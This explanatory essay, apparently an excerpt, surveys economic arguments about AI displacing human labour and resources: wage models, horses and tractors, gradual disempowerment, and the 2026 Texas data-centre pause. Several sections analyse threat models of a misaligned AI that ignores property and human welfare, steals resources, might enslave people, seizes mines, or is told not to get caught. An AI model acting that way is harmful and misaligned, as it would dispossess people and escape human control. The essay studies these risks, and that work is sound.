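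Horses still had a comparative advantage. In the essay's simplified example, a horse can plough one acre a day or move five tons of goods a mile, and a tractor can plough five acres or move 50 tons a mile. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to move ten tons a mile. If the farmer earns less from moving those ten tons than he spends on keeping the horse, he is better off without the horse.

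Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses stay in work. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, didn't fall as much. People could have the same problem if AI made most goods cheap but left land expensive.

Tractors took decades to replace horses and mules on American farms. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) describes a long period when farms used both horses and tractors. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) cites a study of the South which found that using tractors instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. By 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

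Some owners kept old horses out of affection, but many did not. In 1940, the number of horses and mules slaughtered in federally inspected plants was 6% of the number that disappeared from farms. By 1956, the figure had risen to 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

The number of horses has since recovered. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million in 2003. Two other surveys gave lower figures, but one covered only working farms and the other focused on horses kept for company or recreation. A 2015 survey by the US Department of Agriculture found that most places with horses had fewer than ten and were farms, ranches or homes where people kept them for personal use. The Amish still plough with horses for religious reasons, and machines cannot replace horses in horse racing. Most horses today are therefore alive because people like them.

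The comparison between horses and people has limits. Farmers decided how many foals to breed, so the horse population could shrink quickly once horses were no longer needed for work, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. People can also own property, learn new work and refuse to cooperate. These differences give unemployed people protections that horses lacked, but don't guarantee that anyone will pay them enough to live on.

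### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett argues that wages might indeed fall below what a person needs to survive. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, he considers AI that can replace human workers at every task, including physical ones. Building more of it would then be like adding workers to the economy. His model, with land included, is

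Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human or AI), K is capital, such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, each worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is a × Y/L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changed, wages would fall to 1,000^(−0.4), or about 6% of their former level. Barnett thinks this could happen early on, because computers are easier to add than railways. But if capital also grew 1,000-fold, wages would fall only to 1,000^(−0.1), or about half their former level. Technology that was twice as productive would make up for that, and AI might speed up research. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years.

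He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Even at 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the fixed supply of land and energy would push wages down.

The model is even less encouraging about how much land a person could afford. Rent per unit of land is c × Y/W, so

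wage / rent = (a/c) × (W/L).

If the workforce grows 1,000-fold on the same land, a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology does not change this if it only raises wages and rents in the same proportion. It would help only if it let people live on less land or opened up land that nobody could use before. AI might also run in deserts or at sea, which would slow the rise in rents where people live.

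When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and those who are left can demand more. If AIs can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

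Those are long-range guesses, and forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages for other work grow faster than they would have. This is compatible with Barnett's prediction that trouble will come mainly once AI can also do physical work and technological progress has slowed.

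#### Replies to Barnett

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics on Substack, argued in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that comparative advantage would keep human work valuable. Critics replied that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not enough pay to eat, and he accepted that this was logically possible. In a later essay, *What about the horses* (2025), he still expects people to do better than horses, for three reasons.

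In Barnett's model, one AI worker replaces the same number of people in every job. Tabarrok expects the number to vary, with an AI worth perhaps 1,000 programmers but only two economists. A person who does some economics would then free the AI to do a great deal of programming, so more AI would increase what an extra person adds to production. But he admits that wages could fall anyway if the things people make get cheap enough. Nor does an uneven advantage protect workers whose upkeep costs more than their work is worth, just as a farmer may stop buying horses even if engines outperform them by more at some tasks than at others.

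He also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Farmers still earn a good living although food is much cheaper than it was, because machines let each of them grow far more. This is the best explanation of why earlier machines raised wages, but it will hold in future only if it is still worth giving people machines to work with. A company choosing between a machine that helps a person and one that works alone will buy the first only if the person adds enough to cover their pay. Work might also become harder for people to fit into. If most of the staff in an office were AIs that exchanged messages in milliseconds, a human colleague might slow them down.

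Finally, Tabarrok argues that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other people make or do, such as meals served by a waiter. Owners of tractors had no similar reason to spend their profits on horses. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. Barnett had said at the end of his earlier article that he was analysing wages, not welfare, and was broadly optimistic. But people who lost their economic value might also lose political influence, and with it some of their ability to protect their property.

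Ownership therefore matters more than wages in this debate. People who own the machines can live well without working, so low wages need not hurt them. But if an AI dominated people, they would not own it in any useful sense, and if it was also misaligned, it might spend nothing on human services such as waiting tables.

### When a stronger party takes only part

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that does not respect property, gives human welfare no weight, and wants as much zinc as it can get. People own and produce the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

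At first, people can still punish the AI, for instance by cutting off its electricity. The AI will trade rather than steal as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by allowing it, because the threat of punishment is then credible.

Next he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move to a rival's territory and produce zinc there. A patient AI therefore takes only part of the zinc and leaves people enough that they stay.

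In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits in 1993. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who stays in charge of a place does better to leave people a reason to keep working. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, and s what it can take in each later year from people who have lost that reason. Let T be what it gets each year if it takes only part. If it values next year's zinc at δ times this year's, taking part is better when

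δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, this gives 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, because it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. He warns that giving AI only short-term goals to make it safer could therefore make a powerful AI more destructive.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it must pay in advance. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If zinc bought this way is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Otherwise it leaves people alone and they live at subsistence.

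Thompson concludes that people fare worst only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it cares little about the future. Even his better outcomes can be grim. In the second and third cases, the AI never pays for anything and only steals less than it could. He accepts that it might enslave people but argues that a patient owner would still provide food and medical care because healthy slaves produce more. The lame chickens described earlier show how limited such care can be.

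#### If people stop producing what the AI wants

Each of Thompson's cases relies on people producing something the AI can't get without them unless it uses more resources. He defends this with comparative advantage, suggesting that an AI would leave zinc production to people and use its own computing for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. But the difficulty raised by the single robot applies here too, because an AI that can build more machines doesn't have to take computing away from its engineering to produce zinc.

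Suppose the AI in the third case could seize the mines and run them itself, getting 50 a year. That figure replaces s, so the condition becomes 50δ ≥ 60. This can't be true because δ is less than 1, so the AI does better by taking everything, however patient it is.

Patience protects people while they are hard to replace, but if machines could replace them at a high initial cost, patience would give the AI a reason to invest in those machines. Suppose the machines cost 200 at the start. With δ at 0.8, the AI would still prefer to take 40 a year from people. With δ above about 0.93, it would pay for the machines, because it puts more weight on the extra 10 it will get in every later year.

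Slavery in the Caribbean is an example of this danger. Planters in eighteenth-century Jamaica owned people for life, so by Olson's reasoning they had good reason to keep the people they enslaved healthy. But deaths among enslaved people exceeded births, and planters kept up their workforce by buying more captives from Africa. The planters' long-term interest in their estates' output did not protect the workers when the planters could replace them.

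The other protections also weaken if land is more useful to the AI than labour. People who flee to a rival's territory can take their skills with them but must leave their fields behind. Refusing to produce doesn't help much either. If people stop mining zinc, the AI has no mined zinc to steal, but it can still take the mine.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution. They could then pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to prevent worse harm. But they might have nothing the AI wants, and an AI that needed no human help might still want more land and energy.

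#### When people would be most exposed

Human work would be most valuable to an AI at the start, when it would still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. If it killed those workers, it would soon run out of spare parts. Sparing people for their own sake would take only a small share of the AI's resources, but not until much later, when it could draw on the resources of the solar system. The danger would therefore be greatest in between, if machines could do all the work people do while the AI's industry still depended on Earth's land and energy. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether it would happen at all.

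During that time, people could still offer to stay out of the AI's way, much as Grace's ants might agree to leave the kitchen, by promising not to sabotage its power lines or build a rival. The promise would have some value to an AI that people could still hurt, because peace might leave it better off than war. But the AI would have to trust billions of people to keep the promise, and once they could no longer harm it, it would have no reason to keep giving them anything in return.

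## How people could lose resources through markets and institutions

The bargains considered so far have all been between people and a powerful AI, but people could also lose the land and energy they need without any AI taking over. Companies and governments might gradually give work to machines, for ordinary reasons such as cost, until they no longer needed people for much. Institutions have objectives in the sense used here, so people could come to depend on the objectives of companies and governments, even if no AI system had a grand aim of its own.

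People have been displaced in a similar way before. Between about 1807 and 1821, the Sutherland estate in northern Scotland evicted thousands of tenants from its inland valleys, mainly because sheep farmers would pay more rent. The estate's aim was income, though some of its agents were brutal. Tenants moved to small plots on the coast, to cities or abroad. Although their landlord no longer needed them, employers elsewhere did. If AI could do nearly all work, people who lost their land might not find other jobs.

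### Why companies and governments serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because companies and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

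In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to workers. Companies therefore make mostly what people want, and people can pay for it mostly because they work. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. A government that wants skilled taxpayers has a reason to pay for schools. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, its soldiers may refuse to fire on them, even in a dictatorship.

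AI could weaken these ties in several overlapping steps:

1. AI does more and more work at lower cost, and companies that keep using people lose business to those that don't.
2. Less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. More tax comes from AI profits, so governments have less reason to keep people educated and healthy.
3. AI takes over policing and administration, so there are fewer officials who could refuse an order, and protests become easier to predict and stop.
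4. Companies spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace still more people.
5. Land, energy and raw materials go increasingly to uses that most people did not choose.

Workers today can improve their pay by going on strike, but a strike would cost an employer nothing if machines could do the job. Workers' welfare would then depend more on what companies and governments wanted than on anything the workers could do.

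#### Richer people with less electricity

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute when the supply of something is fixed. Suppose companies running AI and households buy electricity at the same price, which settles where together they use the whole supply.

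| | Household spending | AI companies' spending | Units supplied | Price per unit | Units households get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10 | $2 | 120 | $0.10 | 100 |
| AI companies grow | $20 | $100 | 120 | $1.00 | 20 |
| Supply grows too | $20 | $100 | 1,200 | $0.10 | 200 |

In the second row, households have twice as much to spend but get a fifth as much electricity. Real households would cut other spending before giving up that much electricity, so the example exaggerates the loss. The third row shows that households need not lose anything if supply keeps up. Companies can build power stations more easily than anyone can add farmland, so in the long run land is probably the greater worry.

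This resembles habitat loss because the buyers want the resource and don't care who else was using it. But a company that wants someone's land has to buy it from them, at least while property law holds, whereas loggers can take gorillas' habitat without paying the gorillas. People who rent their homes and own little are in a worse position than landowners, much like the tenants in Sutherland.

#### Oil states and pensioners

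Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about governments with the example of states that live largely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to respond to them less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries were less democratic than others, and suggested low taxes as one reason. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy with generous public services.

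Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they show that governments can keep serving people whose labour they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, partly because pensioners vote. However, Norway and these democracies still rely on human officials, police and soldiers, and on the taxes of people who expect to grow old themselves. Neither case can show what would happen if a government needed none of these people.

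### An economy that could run without customers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how industry might stop serving people. In his story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and soon it does most of the managing. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and power start trading mainly with one another, until they can operate together without human workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realise that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, it is too late to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen are gradually depleted until people can no longer survive.

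Critch also tells a version of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks automate to keep up, but both end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, no matter who is in front. Similarly, correcting one company's AI might change little if competition pushed every other company in the same direction.

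Oxygen is the least plausible item on his list. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up roughly 0.1%. Farmland and fresh water are much scarcer, and industry already competes for both.

The loss of farmland in this story would be ordinary habitat loss, while polluted water would be a side effect. But unlike gorillas, who get nothing from the loggers who clear their forest, people would be buying cheap goods from the companies that were using up their farmland. This might make the companies harder to stop, because closing them would hurt the people the closures were meant to protect.

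#### Critch's forecast

In a 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch calls this process industrial dehumanization and puts the chance that it will lead to human extinction at 50%. He sees a further 35% chance that people will die out because they lose control of one of the first AI systems as capable as people, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. He expects most of the danger from industry to arise between 2030 and 2040.

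His figure is so high partly because he thinks 1–10% of people would knowingly tolerate an economy that was replacing humanity, and that these people would gain power as it did so. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, who don't represent humanity as a whole, and his figures are personal judgements.

In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader objects that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. The reader thinks the harder problem would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it. This is a good reply to Critch's forecast of extinction, but it is less reassuring about a slow loss of land and influence, because most steps would benefit somebody and none would look like the end of humanity.

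Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have an interest in keeping people alive. He has started a healthcare company himself. Another reader asked how these industries would keep their political influence if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that, almost by definition, people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. His proposal could therefore help people keep the power they still have, but it probably couldn't help them regain power they had lost.

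### Competition that favours selfish AI

Kulveit and Critch both think that competition would lead companies to use more AI. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would also influence which kinds of AI they used. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that bears ants no ill will, but it makes them climb blades of grass, where cattle swallow them and become its next hosts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same definition to an AI that puts people out of work without knowing what a human is.

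Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it.

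Even a small advantage can add up. Suppose that 1% of AI systems follow the looser rule, and that in each round of copying companies adopt them 10% more often than the rest. After *n* rounds, the ratio of looser to stricter systems is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ.

The looser systems become the majority after 49 rounds, or about four years at one round a month. If inspectors find and remove a tenth of them in every round, the ratio instead changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time, and the looser systems slowly disappear. A penalty can stop the process if it outweighs the advantage, but a country that declined to inspect could become a refuge for the looser systems.

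People do much of this selecting, so it partly resembles animal breeding. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves, and customers who want helpful AI could have a similar effect. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but points out that merely appearing useful does too. Customers also select for their own benefit rather than everyone's. A factory owner might welcome an AI that found a cheap way to dump waste in a river, even if it harmed people downstream.

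Hendrycks's process resembles habitat loss less than Critch's does, because competition gradually changes the stronger party's objectives. Loggers can clear a forest without any such change. AI systems that treat people considerately would lose out first, and people would lose resources only later, if the remaining systems used up those resources.

### Owners, voters and taxes

One objection, which Tabarrok also raised about wages, is that people will own the AIs and receive the profits. This would protect people who own a lot, but the World Inequality Lab estimated in 2021 that the poorer half of the world's adults owned only about 2% of its wealth, so most people would need someone to share the profits with them.

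Wealth may also fail to preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite being far richer when the industrial revolution began. But many aristocratic families remained comfortable for generations, so their history better illustrates a loss of relative power than a loss of what people need to live.

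Owners could also tell their AI systems to look after people. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would presumably not destroy the farmland that fed them. But a board that checked every decision might lose business to one that didn't, so boards might not slow down even if all of them would prefer to do so together. People would have failed to agree, even though their AI systems obeyed them. Governments can sometimes solve such problems by imposing the same rule on everyone. Obedient AI also wouldn't protect people who owned nothing. The Sutherland estate's agents did broadly what the owners wanted, and the tenants still lost their land.

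Voters could make governments tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state needed them less. A government that no longer relies on its citizens' taxes has less reason to keep them productive, and it can threaten to stop paying them. This is a real danger, but pensioners' experience suggests that voters can defend such payments for a long time if elections still decide who governs.

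#### Whether institutions would adapt

Institutions have adapted to earlier upheavals. Britain gave many Highland tenants the vote in 1884, and two years later Parliament passed a law protecting small farmers from arbitrary eviction. The law passed about 65 years after the Sutherland evictions ended, too late for nearly all of those evicted, but it protected later tenants.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions adapted while they still needed people's work and cooperation. They suggest taxing AI profits, limiting what AI systems can own and requiring people to oversee important decisions. They expect these measures to be mostly temporary fixes, since a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that didn't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

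Accounts of these losses may underestimate how much people could reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower anyone permanently. People may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way to regain control. A government that kept staff trained to do the work without the AI would therefore be safer than one that kept only a legal right to switch it off.

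*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI needs a great deal of electricity, so people who control the supply could interrupt that progress.

### Electricity and the Texas pause

In 2025 the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity, up 17% from 415 the year before and around 1.7% of the world total. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that they would use about 945 in 2030, or just under 3%. That would require growth of 14% a year from 2025. Much of this electricity runs ordinary business software, video and storage rather than AI.

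Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they cluster in a few places. They use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. In the American power market that includes Virginia, customers pay power stations, through their bills, for promising to be available. The price of this promise rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. The market's official monitor attributed about $9 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres, although the closure of old power stations also raised the price.

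On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set in July, is 91 gigawatts, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

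Developers will probably never build most of what they have applied for. If data centres drew 90% of the 474 gigawatts all year, they would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours, nearly eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) warns landowners that a place in the queue does not guarantee a project will go ahead.

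The pause also doesn't cover every data centre. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the order exempts approved projects already under construction and data centres that generate all their own power. About 300 large data centres could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the grid, expects to finish the audit by December.

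Texas regulators have had trouble finding out how much power and water data centres use. They asked 377 data-centre companies, and only 28 replied, as Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. In August the regulators admitted to state legislators that they had no explicit authority over some of what the governor had told them to investigate, such as noise and water use, and would rely on developers' voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). The law firm has an interest in the matter, since it has set up an association to lobby for the industry in Texas.

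Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to influence governments in this way. But lobbying is normal for any large industry, and it has not settled the outcome. One senior legislator plans to abolish a tax exemption for data centres. Abbott's critics, including his opponent in this year's election, complain that the pause does too little. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to news linked in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

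Data centres and households therefore already compete for the same electricity, and how much each gets depends on prices and politics. This competition involves no malice, and it is not evidence that any AI system wants electricity. Companies applied for the power because they expect customers to pay for computing, and the Texas order covers cryptocurrency and cloud storage as well as AI.

The pause is evidence that people would notice such a conflict and act on it. It is weaker evidence about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because Texas politicians still need human voters and taxpayers. Some developers can also avoid the pause by building their own power stations, but these will still use land and fuel that other people might have wanted.
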